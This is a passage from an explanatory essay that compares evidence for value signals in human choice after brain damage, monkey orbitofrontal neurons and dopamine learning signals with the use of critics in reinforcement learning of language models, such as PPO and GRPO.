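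A large neural network has to use one set of weights for many situations, so O'Donoghue and colleagues expect their result to hold only approximately for such networks, and only if they are flexible enough.

Many methods for training language models replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. The ideal policy then depends on both value and the earlier model's probabilities. If the earlier model chose two words with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27 and the ideal new one does the same, the implied difference in value is 0, not 1. An observer therefore has to compare the two models' probabilities, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) cautions that even this comparison might not give consistent values partway through training. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, cite the formula as a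 reason to look for value information inside language models, not as proof that it is there.

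## How people choose after damage to the brain's valuation areas

Consistent choices reveal little about the mechanism behind them, but inconsistent ones can reveal more, especially if they appear after damage to one part of the brain. If people rank options using a value component in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, someone who loses that region should struggle with even the simplest choices, such as between apples and pears. They might be unable to choose at all, like Elliot, who drove from restaurant to restaurant and still couldn't pick one. Or they might fall back on habits and rules that don't use value, and their preferences could become circular, like the renter's.

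### Circular choices after the damage

In 2007, Fellows and Farah looked for circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Fellows (2010), in *Damaged Self, Damaged Control*, explains that people saw every possible pair of options within each of three categories (foods, colours and famous people) and said which one they preferred. No single answer could be wrong, so the researchers looked for conflicts among each person's answers. They ranked the options by how often that person had picked them, then counted the choices that went against the ranking. Patients with ventromedial damage made more of these choices than either healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes.

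Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) found in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* that patients with this damage were more likely than others to break a rule from economics called the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Someone breaks the axiom if they take snack bundle A when bundle B is also on offer, then later take B when they could have had everything in A and more. The axiom also covers longer chains of choices, and a person satisfies it exactly when some set of values fits everything they chose.

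Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, repeated the first study with 15 ventromedial patients, 8 people with other frontal damage and 23 healthy people. This time they used five categories, including vegetables, landscapes and puppies, each with 12 options that made 66 pairs. The ventromedial patients were again the least consistent. They did not differ reliably from the others in judging which line was longer or which man looked older, so their trouble was mainly with preferences. Three of them had also taken part in the 2007 study, but the result was the same without those three. Seven had taken part in the snack study, so that study is not independent evidence.

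The patients took about as long to choose as healthy people and, like them, were slower when the two options were close together in their own ranking. If all the options had seemed about equally good to the patients, the distance between two options should have mattered less. If they had been answering before they finished comparing, they should have been faster. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues suggested instead that the patients compare definite values each time, but that the value they attach to an option changes from one choice to the next.

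### Incoherent or merely unsteady

Suppose one person picks painting A over B 70 per cent of the time, B over C 70 per cent of the time, and A over C 80 per cent of the time. This person has a clear favourite but does not always choose it. If a researcher asks about each pair once, there is a 17 per cent chance that the answers will form a circle (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2 for one direction plus 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 for the other). Another person always picks A over B, B over C and C over A. This person's choices never vary, but they don't form a coherent ranking. After one round of questions, the two people may have given the same three answers.

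All the earlier studies had presented each pair only once, so their results could not distinguish incoherent patients from unsteady ones. Incoherent patients would probably be following rules or habits without using value, which would mean the ventromedial cortex is necessary for choosing by value. Unsteady patients could still be choosing by value, in which case the region would only help keep the values stable.

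Repeating the questions makes a test possible. Suppose that a person always chooses according to some ranking, but that the ranking can change between choices. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. So if we score each statement 1 when a ranking agrees with it and 0 otherwise, the first two scores minus the third can never exceed 1. The same must be true of the average over all the person's rankings:

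P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

P is the probability of each choice. The condition, known as a *triangle inequality*, must hold for every set of three options, however we label them A, B and C.

| Chooser | A over B | B over C | A over C | Left side of the inequality | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteady, with a favourite | 70% | 70% | 80% | 0.6 | Yes |
| Always follows a circle | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2.0 | No |
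| Leans towards a circle | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0.8 | Yes |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | Yes |

### Asking the same question fifteen times

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, used this test on 13 patients with ventromedial damage, 10 people with other frontal damage and 20 healthy people. Each category had five options. Everyone chose 15 times from each of the ten possible pairs, and nearly everyone did so over two sessions on different days. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage have more unstable but still fundamentally transitive preferences* (2018), a preprint of the same study, lists the options: five Monet paintings, five brands of milk chocolate, and five gambles that each paid $8.80 on average. The researchers wanted options of similar appeal, because people rarely contradict themselves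 when one option is much better.

Each person took three tests, one per category. None of the patients' 39 tests showed a statistically significant violation. People with other frontal damage had one violation in 30 tests, and healthy people had five in 60, four of them with gambles. With 129 tests and a 5 per cent threshold, chance alone could produce about six violations, so no group showed much sign of incoherent preferences.

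This is strong evidence against one form of the original prediction. If the patients had reliably followed a rule that produces circular choices, like the renter's, they would have failed the test. They were also unlikely to pass by chance, since only about one in twenty sets of ten percentages drawn at random between 0 and 100 satisfies all the inequalities.

But passing the test is weaker evidence that the patients were choosing by value. As the table shows, someone who tosses a coin also passes, and so does someone with a mild tendency to choose in a circle, picking A over B, B over C and C over A. Suppose a person switches equally often between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Each ranking is coherent, yet this person will make each of the circular choices two times out of three. The test therefore can't detect a circle unless the person follows it more than two-thirds of the time. Noise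 also pushes every percentage towards 50, so the patients' unsteadiness would have made any incoherence harder to find.

The patients were not choosing at random, however. Yu and colleagues give the full percentages for four of them, selected because they had made unusually many circular choices in another part of the study. One of the four rejected the same painting in 59 of 60 choices. Another preferred one painting to the other only 53 to 73 per cent of the time in every pair, which is hard to distinguish from chance, but picked one gamble over another 93 per cent of the time.

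To measure unsteadiness directly, Yu and colleagues fitted a *drift diffusion model* to the choices and response times. In this model, a running total moves towards the option the person usually ranks higher, and does so faster when the two options are further apart in the ranking. Random noise pushes the total up and down, and the person chooses when the total reaches a threshold. The noise averaged 0.12 in the ventromedial patients, 0.09 in healthy people and 0.07 in people with other frontal damage. It was the only one of the model's five quantities that differed reliably between the groups, although the difference between the ventromedial patients and healthy people only just reached significance (p = 0.047).

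More noise should also produce faster mistakes, because random fluctuations sometimes push the total quickly to the wrong threshold. When patients went against their own usual ranking, they took 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for healthy people. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues had found no general difference in speed, but they had not analyzed these choices separately.

In the second part of the study, people chose once from each pair in a larger set of options, as in the earlier research. The ventromedial patients went against their own ranking in 9.9 per cent of choices, compared with 5.7 per cent for healthy people. These patients therefore seem similar to those in the earlier studies, whose circular choices may also have come from unsteady preferences. Patients whose choices were noisier in the first part tended to make more circular choices in the second.

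Yu and colleagues conclude that the region makes preferences strong and reliable, but that people can choose rationally without it. The region need not compute value to have this effect. They also suggest that it might help people remember their earlier choices, or recognise the experiment as a familiar situation and return to the same preferences.

### Damage to other regions

People with frontal damage outside the ventromedial region went against their own rankings in 9.1 per cent of choices, almost as often as the ventromedial patients, which did not fit the earlier studies. Yu and colleagues suggest this may be because their study included gambles, since other frontal areas seem to matter for decisions about risk. But they found no sign that the differences between groups depended on the category of option. The people with other frontal damage showed no extra noise in the repeated choices,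 and none of them made significantly more circular choices than healthy people, whereas four of the ventromedial patients did. So it is unclear how specific the problem is to the ventromedial cortex.

Damage well outside the frontal lobes can have a similar effect. In *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* (2017), Enkavi, Weber and colleagues tested 31 people with epilepsy and scarring in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They compared them with 30 people whose epilepsy began outside the temporal lobes and with 30 healthy people. Everyone saw each of the 190 possible pairs of 20 chocolate bars once and picked one bar from each pair. They knew they would receive their pick from one randomly selected pair.

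Twenty bars also form 1,140 sets of three. Choices within a set are circular if someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The hippocampal patients' choices were circular in 6.1 per cent of sets, or about 69 sets per patient, compared with 3.4 per cent for the other people with epilepsy and 2.8 per cent for healthy people. Random choices would be circular in 25 per cent of sets, because two of the eight possible answer patterns for three pairs are circular. In a simulation, Enkavi and colleagues matched the hippocampal patients' result by making random error account for 30 per cent of each option's utility.

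People may work out what a chocolate bar is worth to them partly from memories of eating it, and hippocampal damage may make those memories harder to use. Enkavi and colleagues think this is a more likely explanation for the patients' circles than forgetting their earlier answers. If forgetting were the cause, long gaps between related choices should have increased circles most in the patients. Circles were more common when the three choices were far apart in the session, but equally so in all the groups. Among the 16 patients with suitable brain scans, those with more hippocampal damage tended to have more circles.

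There are two reasons for caution. Each pair appeared only once, so the patients' preferences could have been stable but contradictory, rather than changing from one choice to the next. The comparison task, picking the larger of two numbers, was also so easy that hardly anyone made mistakes. The patients may therefore have trouble with difficult choices in general, not only those involving value.

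Still, if the brain assembles value from several sources, losing one should make choices noisier but still possible, which is roughly what happened in both groups of patients. Vaidya and Fellows (2020), in *Under construction*, likewise conclude from patient and imaging studies that areas on the side of the frontal lobes also help people judge options with many features. These findings are compatible with a common scale, but not with the ventromedial cortex being the only place where the brain puts options on it.

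### When a food loses its appeal

In all these experiments the options were in plain view and their value had no particular reason to change. In *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, Reber, Feinstein and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when it does change, using a test from animal research called *outcome devaluation*. *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) describes the procedure. Six patients with ventromedial damage learned that one button delivered a sweet food and another a savoury food, which they liked equally. They pressed the buttons freely for a while to collect food for later. Then they ate as much as they could of one food and went back to the buttons, knowing they would have to eat whatever they collected.

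After they were full of one food, healthy people and people with temporal lobe damage pressed the button for that food less often. The ventromedial patients pressed it as often as before. They had learned normally which button delivered which food, and when asked, they rated the food they were full of as less desirable, just as the other groups did.

So some part of these patients' brains registered that the food had lost its appeal, but this didn't affect which button they pressed. They resembled the navigation program that shows the passenger an accurate estimate for each route but doesn't use it to choose. According to Manohar and Akam, someone who goes only by how often a button has brought a reward will keep pressing it, just as the route-picking policy doesn't respond to the empty tank.

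This may also explain why the patients did so much better with paintings and chocolate. People can judge two paintings directly by looking at them, but to choose between two buttons they have to connect each button to a food, and the food to how full they are.

However, Manohar and Akam point out a flaw in the design. The machines kept delivering food during the final test, so healthy people could have learned to press the old button less after seeing the unwanted food arrive, without thinking ahead. In that case, the patients' problem might be a general difficulty in changing a learned behaviour. To find out, researchers could hold back the food until the test is over. They could also make one button stop working and see whether the patients stop pressing it.

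Studies of *reversal learning* provide independent evidence of such a difficulty. In these studies, a person first learns which of two pictures brings a reward, and then the rewards switch. The review *Economic and social values in the brain* reports that patients with ventromedial damage have trouble after the switch in nearly all the studies. Fellows describes an experiment that may explain why. Patients learned as well as other people from positive feedback, but much less than others from negative feedback. That could make it hard to abandon a picture, a deck of cards or a button that no longer brings a reward.

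### What the patients can and cannot do

Ventromedial damage most clearly impairs adjusting to change, one of the three jobs that value might do. Its effects on learning are mixed. According to *Economic and social values in the brain*, patients usually learn normally when an option always brings the same result, but their learning is less predictable when the result varies. They can learn which action leads to reward, but have more trouble learning which picture does. Damage higher up in the middle of the frontal lobes tends to have the opposite effect.

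Damage to the valuation areas affects choices between familiar options least. According to the same review, the effects on consistency are small and do not appear in every study, and patients can still decide readily. Results on risk and on waiting for larger rewards conflict, perhaps because inconsistent choices look different from one study to the next. The damage can even improve some decisions. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021), people chose the option more likely to win and then bet money on it. Healthy people's bets depended partly on their previous bet, and people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex showed less of this bias.

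Unsteady preferences and trouble adjusting when rewards change may have separate causes. Of the eight patients studied by Henri-Bhargava and colleagues who had also done a reversal task, one was extremely inconsistent in the preference task but nearly normal at reversal. One patient can't settle the matter, but this result is a reason not to assume that damage to a single value component explains both problems.

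These conclusions come from a small number of patients. Yu and colleagues recruited from the same two patient registries as Henri-Bhargava and colleagues, so some people may have taken part in several of the studies. The damage was also often incomplete. Of Henri-Bhargava's 15 patients, ten had damage on only one side of the brain. The five with damage on both sides each made about 40 inconsistent choices out of 330, compared with about 24 for the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but it leaves open the possibility that complete damage would be much worse. In some patients the damage extended beyond the ventromedial region and may have cut connections between intact areas. Half of the brain-damaged people in Yu's study had been injured more than ten years earlier, which gave other regions a long time to take over.

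For these reasons, the patients' ability to choose shows only that people can choose without much of the ventromedial cortex, not that they can choose without any value signal. *Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward* raises the possibility that the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum, calculate expected reward on their own, and that the ventromedial cortex adjusts the result to fit the situation. Studies of effort give this idea some support. People normally move faster when more money is at stake. Ventromedial damage moderately weakens this effect, but damage to the lower part of the basal ganglia can abolish it.

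## Whether neurons and dopamine carry values or something else

Studies of brain damage show what people can still do without a region. To find out what the region's neurons normally do, researchers record them while an animal chooses. Much of this work concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, where Rolls thinks the brain computes how much a reward is worth, and dopamine, which may carry the errors used to correct these estimates.

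### Monkeys choosing between juices

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published what WashU Medicine describes as the first concrete evidence that brains calculate and compare values. Their monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. Suppose a monkey offered one drop of grape juice or three drops of peppermint tea picks each equally often. To this monkey, a drop of grape juice is worth three drops of tea, so the researchers can express the value of any offer in drops of tea. They can then look for neurons whose firing rates vary with these values.

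Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three kinds:

- *Offer value cells* follow the value of one particular juice on offer, whether or not the monkey takes it.
- *Chosen value cells* follow the value of whatever the monkey takes.
- *Chosen juice cells* indicate which juice it takes, regardless of the amount.

The firing did not depend on which side each juice appeared on or which way the monkey had to move, so these neurons were not simply encoding a planned movement. The offer value cells are a good candidate for a readable value signal because they carry information beyond which option the monkey chooses, and Hayden and Niv acknowledge that responses of this kind also change with how full an animal is.

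The recordings are less clear about whether the monkey uses the signal. When a monkey has no clear preference between two offers, random variation in the activity of its offer value cells predicts its choice slightly better than chance. This link is weaker than the one researchers typically find between sensory neurons and an animal's judgements about what it sees. As Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine, "value signals can guide all sorts of behaviors, not just choice".

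### Changing the choice with an electric current

In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Weikang Shi, Katherine Conen and Padoa-Schioppa tried to change monkeys' choices by stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex. Neurons for different juices sit side by side there, so an electrode excites both kinds. The researchers found two ways around this problem.

In the first experiment, the monkey saw two offers in turn, and the researchers applied a strong current (at least 100 microamps) during one of them. Stimulation during either offer made the monkey favour the other. Stimulation during the second offer also made choices more erratic, perhaps because that is when the monkey compares the two.

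The second experiment showed both offers at once and used a weaker current of 50 microamps. It relied on *range adaptation*, the tendency of these neurons to adjust their firing to the range of values available. Suppose offers of juice A in one session are worth between 0 and 10, and offers of juice B between 0 and 5. If the neurons for each juice fire between 0 and 10 times a second, one extra spike a second corresponds to 1 unit of value for A but half a unit for B. A current that adds one spike a second to both groups should therefore push choices towards A.

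The monkeys did favour the juice with the wider range. Across sessions, the size of this bias correlated with the difference between the ranges at r = 0.53 in one monkey and r = 0.29 in the other. In 33 pairs of consecutive sessions, the researchers kept the same juices and left the electrode in place, changing only the amounts on offer. The bias usually shifted in the predicted direction.

The prediction also depends on how the decision circuit processes the signal. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) reports that changing the range of offers does not change monkeys' preferences, even though the neurons rescale their firing. The decision circuit must therefore correct for the range. If it didn't, an extra spike would count equally for both juices, and we would not expect the weak current to favour either.

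The published *Peer Review File* contains several doubts raised by the journal's referees, along with the researchers' replies. One referee pointed out that strong currents can excite fibres that only pass through the area. The researchers could not rule this out, but they replied that in mice, switching the area off with light, which does not affect passing fibres, also made choices more erratic. Another referee suggested that stimulated monkeys might be unable to evaluate either offer and so fall back on the juice they had been choosing most, which also tended to have the wider range. But in 31 sessions in which the monkeys chose the two juices about equally often, the bias still followed the range.

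The orbitofrontal cortex seems to contain a causal value signal, at least for choices between two juices. The researchers attribute the range-dependent bias to the offer value cells. Chosen juice cells don't adapt to the range, and chosen value cells adapt to a single range for both juices, so exciting either kind should not favour the juice with the wider range. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) goes further, calling the recordings and stimulation together a "long-sought validation" of the idea of value.

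This does not yet show that there is a separate value component. The offer value cells come closest, but the orbitofrontal cortex also contains cells that reflect the finished choice. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) found that when a second option appears, many neurons there track the difference in value between the two. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) reports that weak stimulation could disrupt the comparison without altering the values of the offers. The region therefore seems to help make the choice as well as supply the values for it.

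It is also unclear whether animals need the orbitofrontal cortex to choose. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner and colleagues found that switching off the medial part in rats did not affect economic choice, as they had earlier found for the lateral part. The procedure had evidently worked, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in a different task known to depend on the medial part. But in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) found that switching off the corresponding area in mice severely disrupted choices between juices.

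The conflict may partly reflect differences between species and tasks, and other regions could also contribute to decisions. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) lists value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, part of the striatum and part of the thalamus, and notes that interfering with any of these can also influence decisions. If several regions carry value, stimulating one could bias a choice even though the animal could still choose without that region.

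### What else the neurons might be tracking

Hayden and Niv doubt that the recordings show value, which they define strictly as a good's worth on a universal scale. One reason is that a neuron's response to an option can depend on the alternative. In a 1999 study by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to option B when the alternative was a better option, A, but strongly when it was a worse option, C. From a strong response, an observer could infer that B is the better of the two, but not how much B is worth. Such a response also looks like the result of a comparison, and it doesn't show where the values being compared came from.

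In 2008, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad mixed choices between options A and B, B and C, and C and A in the same session, and found that the neurons for B responded the same way whatever the alternative was. Hayden and Niv cite this result but say that most other results show some dependence on the alternatives. Range adaptation could explain part of the disagreement, because neurons that have adjusted to a run of poor offers will respond strongly to a mediocre one. Hayden and Niv consider this explanation but think it is simpler to suppose that the neurons encode relative preference.

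A neuron's firing rate can't be a fixed measure of value, because five spikes a second may represent 5 units of value in one session and 2.5 in another. In a 2016 study, Xie and Padoa-Schioppa replaced juices A and B with new ones, and neurons that had tracked A kept their role but began to track a new juice, C. This is compatible with comparing the currently available goods on one scale, but the firing rates don't give each good a permanent value.

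Hayden and Niv also suspect that some neurons track *which* reward is coming, regardless of its value. Firing rises with value in some orbitofrontal neurons, falls in others, and has no relation to value in most. If each neuron responded arbitrarily to each of three juices, its responses could come in six orders, one running from the worst juice to the best and one the reverse. A third of such neurons would therefore seem to track value by chance. This is a serious problem for experiments with only a few options, but less so when each juice comes in many amounts and firing rises steadily with the amount.

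Hayden and Niv (2021) suggest a stricter test, which to their knowledge nobody had done. A monkey would see two pictures that it had never seen together, each signalling 0.1 ml of juice. If the neurons track value, their response should resemble the response to a single picture that signals 0.2 ml. In a 2019 study by Pastor-Bernier and colleagues, monkeys chose between bundles of two juices, and some orbitofrontal neurons followed the combined value of a bundle. This shows that the neurons can combine goods, but Hayden and Niv's test requires the response to a new pair to match the response to one larger reward. A match would be impressive, but a mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the monkey might not realise that the two pictures add up.

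Hayden and Niv's objection about attention is less convincing. Drawing people's attention to an item can make them prefer it, and orbitofrontal activity changes along with the preference. Hayden and Niv count this against a value signal because the item's economic worth has not changed. But someone who thinks of value as subjective can say that attention changed the value and that the neurons tracked it correctly. Hayden and Niv recognise that researchers infer value from preference, and so have no independent measure to show that a neuron tracks one and not the other. They call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem". It is a good reason to doubt that recordings alone can settle the dispute. The stimulation experiments avoid part of the problem because they show that the activity affects choice, whether or not one calls it value.

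### Dopamine as a prediction error

Value might matter for learning even if an animal doesn't use it to choose, and the main evidence for this comes from dopamine. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) gives a recent demonstration of the classic finding. Rats heard one sound that came before a food pellet and another that did not. At first, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, in the lower striatum, rose sharply when the pellet arrived. With training, this response shrank and the response to the sound before the pellet grew.

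A reward prediction error behaves in much the same way. In the corridor example, the error at the exit falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 over the first three episodes, as the system learns to expect the reward. From the second episode onwards, an error also appears one step earlier, on entering the corridor. A rat can't predict when the sound will start, so the sound keeps producing a positive error. Dopamine also tends to dip when an expected reward doesn't arrive, which matches a negative error.

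If dopamine carries an error in predicting reward, some part of the brain must hold a learned prediction of reward, or value, but it need not hold a value for each option. Hayden and Niv point out that an actor-critic system produces the same error using only the value of the overall situation, while its actor stores tendencies to act. So the classic finding that dopamine carries this error is evidence that the brain uses value in learning, but much weaker evidence about how the animal chooses.

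### Dopamine as a learning rate

A signal that resembles an error might also do something else. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) trained nine thirsty mice with their heads held still. A tone sounded for half a second, and sweetened water arrived one second after it ended, whatever the mouse did. The mice learned to collect the water sooner, partly by licking in advance and partly by reacting faster. A REINFORCE-type policy learner fitted their behaviour better than a value learner did.

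Mice with larger dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials licked less before the water arrived by the end of training and were slower to collect it (r = 0.81 between the early response and the final delay). If dopamine bursts reinforced whatever the mouse had just done, these mice should have learned better than the others.

The researchers proposed that another signal, the *performance error*, indicates whether the mouse collected the water sooner or later than expected, and that dopamine sets how much the mouse learns from that error. Dopamine would then act like the learning rate α in the earlier formulas, which affects the size of a change but not its direction.

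This leads to the odd prediction that extra learning from trials with early licking should make a mouse lick less in advance. A mouse that licks early is already doing about as well as it can, so chance variation will mostly make it slower than it expects. On trials without early licking, chance variation mostly makes it faster than expected, so extra learning should encourage early licking. The researchers roughly doubled the normal dopamine response to water, after early licking in one group of mice and after no early licking in another. The first group ended up licking less in advance than the second.

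When the stimulation was much stronger and longer, the result reversed, and mice stimulated after early licking licked more. When a flash of light came before dopamine stimulation, mice developed a dopamine response to the flash only if the stimulation was several times larger than a normal reward response. Coddington and colleagues note that many experiments use stimulation this strong. Some of the evidence that dopamine teaches values may therefore come from unnaturally strong stimulation.

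In the experiments that tied stimulation to licking, each stimulated group had only four to six mice, and the task involved no choice between options. The paper's model removes the stored forecast of reward, but it still evaluates each attempt, because its performance error compares a result with an expectation.

### A dopamine signal for unexpected actions

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports on mice that did have to choose. A mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones, and went to a port on the left or right for a reward. The researchers measured dopamine in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and in the tail of the striatum, at the back.

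In the ventral striatum, dopamine responded strongly to reward. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site and hardly responded to the outcome. Greenstreet and colleagues argue that this dopamine signal in the tail carries an *action prediction error*, the difference between what the animal does and how strongly it expected to do it. If a mouse goes left after low tones nine times in ten, going left produces an error of about 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. On the mouse's first day, when it goes left half the time, the error is 0.5.

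The tail signal behaved this way in several tests. It shrank as the mice learned, even after the researchers accounted for changes in how fast and how far the mice turned. It was smaller when a mouse repeated its last response to the same sound. It grew when white noise replaced a familiar sound, so that the mouse made a familiar movement in an unfamiliar situation. It did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than usual, or when the mouse could expect more or less reward.

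To test whether the signal drives learning, the researchers triggered dopamine release in the tail as the mice chose. Over a session, the mice increasingly favoured the response that the stimulation had accompanied. Stimulation did not change the choice on the same trial, and it had no effect when given at the time of the outcome. The mice also did not seek out places where they received it, which suggests that they did not experience it as a reward. The signal seems to strengthen the link between a sound and a movement because the mouse made that movement, like the habit process in Collins's model of people pressing keys.

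But a mouse can't learn which response is right from repetition alone. Greenstreet and colleagues simulated a learner with only action prediction errors. It began by going left and right at random, strengthened both habits equally, and never learned the task. A learner with only reward prediction errors did learn it. A learner with both learned fastest, because once reward had made the correct response more common, repetition reinforced it further.

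The mice showed a similar division of labour. Silencing output neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but it consistently altered choices once the mice were right more than about 65 per cent of the time. In fully trained mice, silencing the tail impaired performance, while silencing a part of the striatum nearer the middle did not. So a mouse may need a value signal to learn which port to choose, then rely mostly on a stored habit to choose it. Greenstreet and colleagues say the habits come to store the long-term value of a response, although value never directly reinforced them.

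This is the best evidence so far that brains contain something like a trained actor that keeps working after its critic is gone. A habit stored without regard to outcomes also shares the actor's weakness, in that it will not change just because the animal no longer wants the reward.

However, other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats such as a puff of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw such responses in their own mice. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

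### Errors about things with no value

Dopamine can also signal prediction errors that involve neither reward nor action. Before pairing any sound with food, Costa and colleagues played rats two pairs of sounds, A then B and C then D, with no outcome after either pair. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose at each sound, and this response faded with repetition, as expected if it reflected novelty. But it faded faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict from the preceding sound.

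Two further groups of rats helped to rule out simpler explanations. In one group, the researchers reversed the order, so that B came before A and D before C, and the responses to B and D returned at once. In the other, they swapped the second sounds, so that A led to D and C led to B. The responses to B and D increased again, although each still followed another sound. The rats had evidently learned which sound to expect, and dopamine reflected the mismatch between that sound and the one they heard.

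Costa and colleagues doubt that the possibility of being useful makes new sounds valuable, since rats in earlier studies would not work to hear sounds trained in this way. They also argue that if the sounds were rewards, responses to A and C should have grown with training, as responses to a sound that precedes food do.

The same recording sites later showed ordinary reward prediction errors. Costa and colleagues conclude that dopamine carries errors about many kinds of events, not only about value. If they are right, a burst of dopamine is not by itself evidence that an animal has calculated a value.

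The rats later used what they had learned about the neutral sounds. Once B predicted food, they searched for food when they heard A, although A had never been paired with food. They must have combined the fact that A leads to B with the fact that B leads to food. With the orbitofrontal cortex switched off, the rats still responded to B but no longer clearly favoured A over C. The region may therefore matter most when an animal has to work out a value it has never experienced directly. That would help explain why rats can sometimes make familiar choices without it.

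### People who prefer a punishment

Experiments raise a similar question about whether people learn what each option is worth or only which to favour. *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015) reports that people preferred the less punishing option of one pair to the less rewarding option of another. A policy learner could make this mistake, but Palminteri and colleagues explain it with a value learner that compares each result with what is normal in its context.

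Suppose that one pair of options can win £1 and another pair can lose £1.

| Option | Chance of the win or loss | Average result | Average for the pair | Value relative to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better winning option | 75% | +75p | +50p | +25p |
| Worse winning option | 25% | +25p | +50p | −25p |
| Better losing option | 25% | −25p | −50p | +25p |
| Worse losing option | 75% | −75p | −50p | −25p |

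Someone who stores average results will choose the worse winning option over the better losing option, because +25p is more than −25p, while someone who stores relative values will do the opposite. Relative values also help people learn to avoid losses. Successfully avoiding a loss produces a result of zero, which gives a learner little reason to repeat the action unless the learner compares it with an expected loss of 50p.

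Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, add a second adjustment, in which people rescale values to the range available. If the stake in the winning pair above were £10, its worse option would be worth £2.50 on average. A learner that subtracts the pair's average and divides by the stake would value that option at −0.25. It would value the better option of a £1 pair at +0.25, although that option is worth only 75p on average, and so would prefer the 75p to the £2.50. Rescaling makes small stakes as easy to learn about as large ones, but it also produces irrational preferences like this one.

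The monkeys' neurons also rescale, but the monkeys' preferences don't shift with the range, possibly because they choose within the range their neurons have adapted to, whereas people in these experiments learn about an option in one context and are then offered it in another.

With both adjustments, a value learner looks very much like a policy learner. It no longer has one fixed scale for all goods, but it still stores an estimate for each option and corrects it using a prediction error. Brain imaging is one way to tell the two apart. In *Signals in human striatum are appropriate for policy update* (2011), Li and Daw scanned people who saw the rewards from both options. Activity in the striatum changed in opposite directions with the reward a person received and the reward they missed, but it did not change with the reward they expected.

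The opposite responses alone don't rule out relative values. If a person receives r and misses m, comparing r with the average of the two gives r − (r + m)/2 = (r − m)/2, which also rises with r and falls with m. The lack of an expectation effect is a bigger problem for a value learner, which should subtract its current estimate from the result before learning from it. But a scanner measures blood oxygen across many neurons at once. In Greenstreet's mice, dopamine responded to reward just in front of the tail of the striatum but barely in the tail itself, so a scan could easily mix signals that have different functions.

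## What artificial systems gain from a learned value function

Engineers can train the same AI network on the same tasks with and without a critic, the component that predicts reward, and compare the results. Animal studies don't allow such a clean comparison, because nobody can remove the reward predictions from a mouse's brain without changing the rest of it.

What such a comparison shows depends on what the value function was for. A chess program could use one in four ways:

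- *Steadying updates.* After a game, training compares the result with the result the program expected. The expected result serves as a baseline, as in REINFORCE.
- *Assigning credit early.* If the expected score falls from 0.6 to 0.2 after a move, training can discourage that move without waiting for the game to end.
- *Guiding search.* A program that looks ahead can't follow every line of play to the end, so it estimates the value of the positions where it stops.
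- *Picking the action.* The program plays the move with the highest value.

An inaccurate baseline only makes learning noisier, but inaccurate estimates that replace the real outcome push the policy in the wrong direction.

### Replacing the critic with a group of answers

At first, developers mostly used *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO) to train language models by reinforcement learning. PPO is an actor-critic method that limits how much each update changes the policy. The language model is the policy, and each action is a *token* (a word or part of a word). After each token, the critic estimates the reward that the finished answer will receive.

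Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed the critic for two reasons. It is typically a second network about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory and computing power. It is also hard to train, because the reward usually arrives only after the last token, while the critic has to be accurate at every token. Their method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and scores each answer against the others:

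score = (r − m)/s

Here r is the answer's reward, m is the group's average reward, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward m is 0.25 and the standard deviation s is 0.433. Each correct answer scores 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely. A wrong answer may contain nine good steps and one bad one, but all ten get the same score, so training makes the good steps less likely too.

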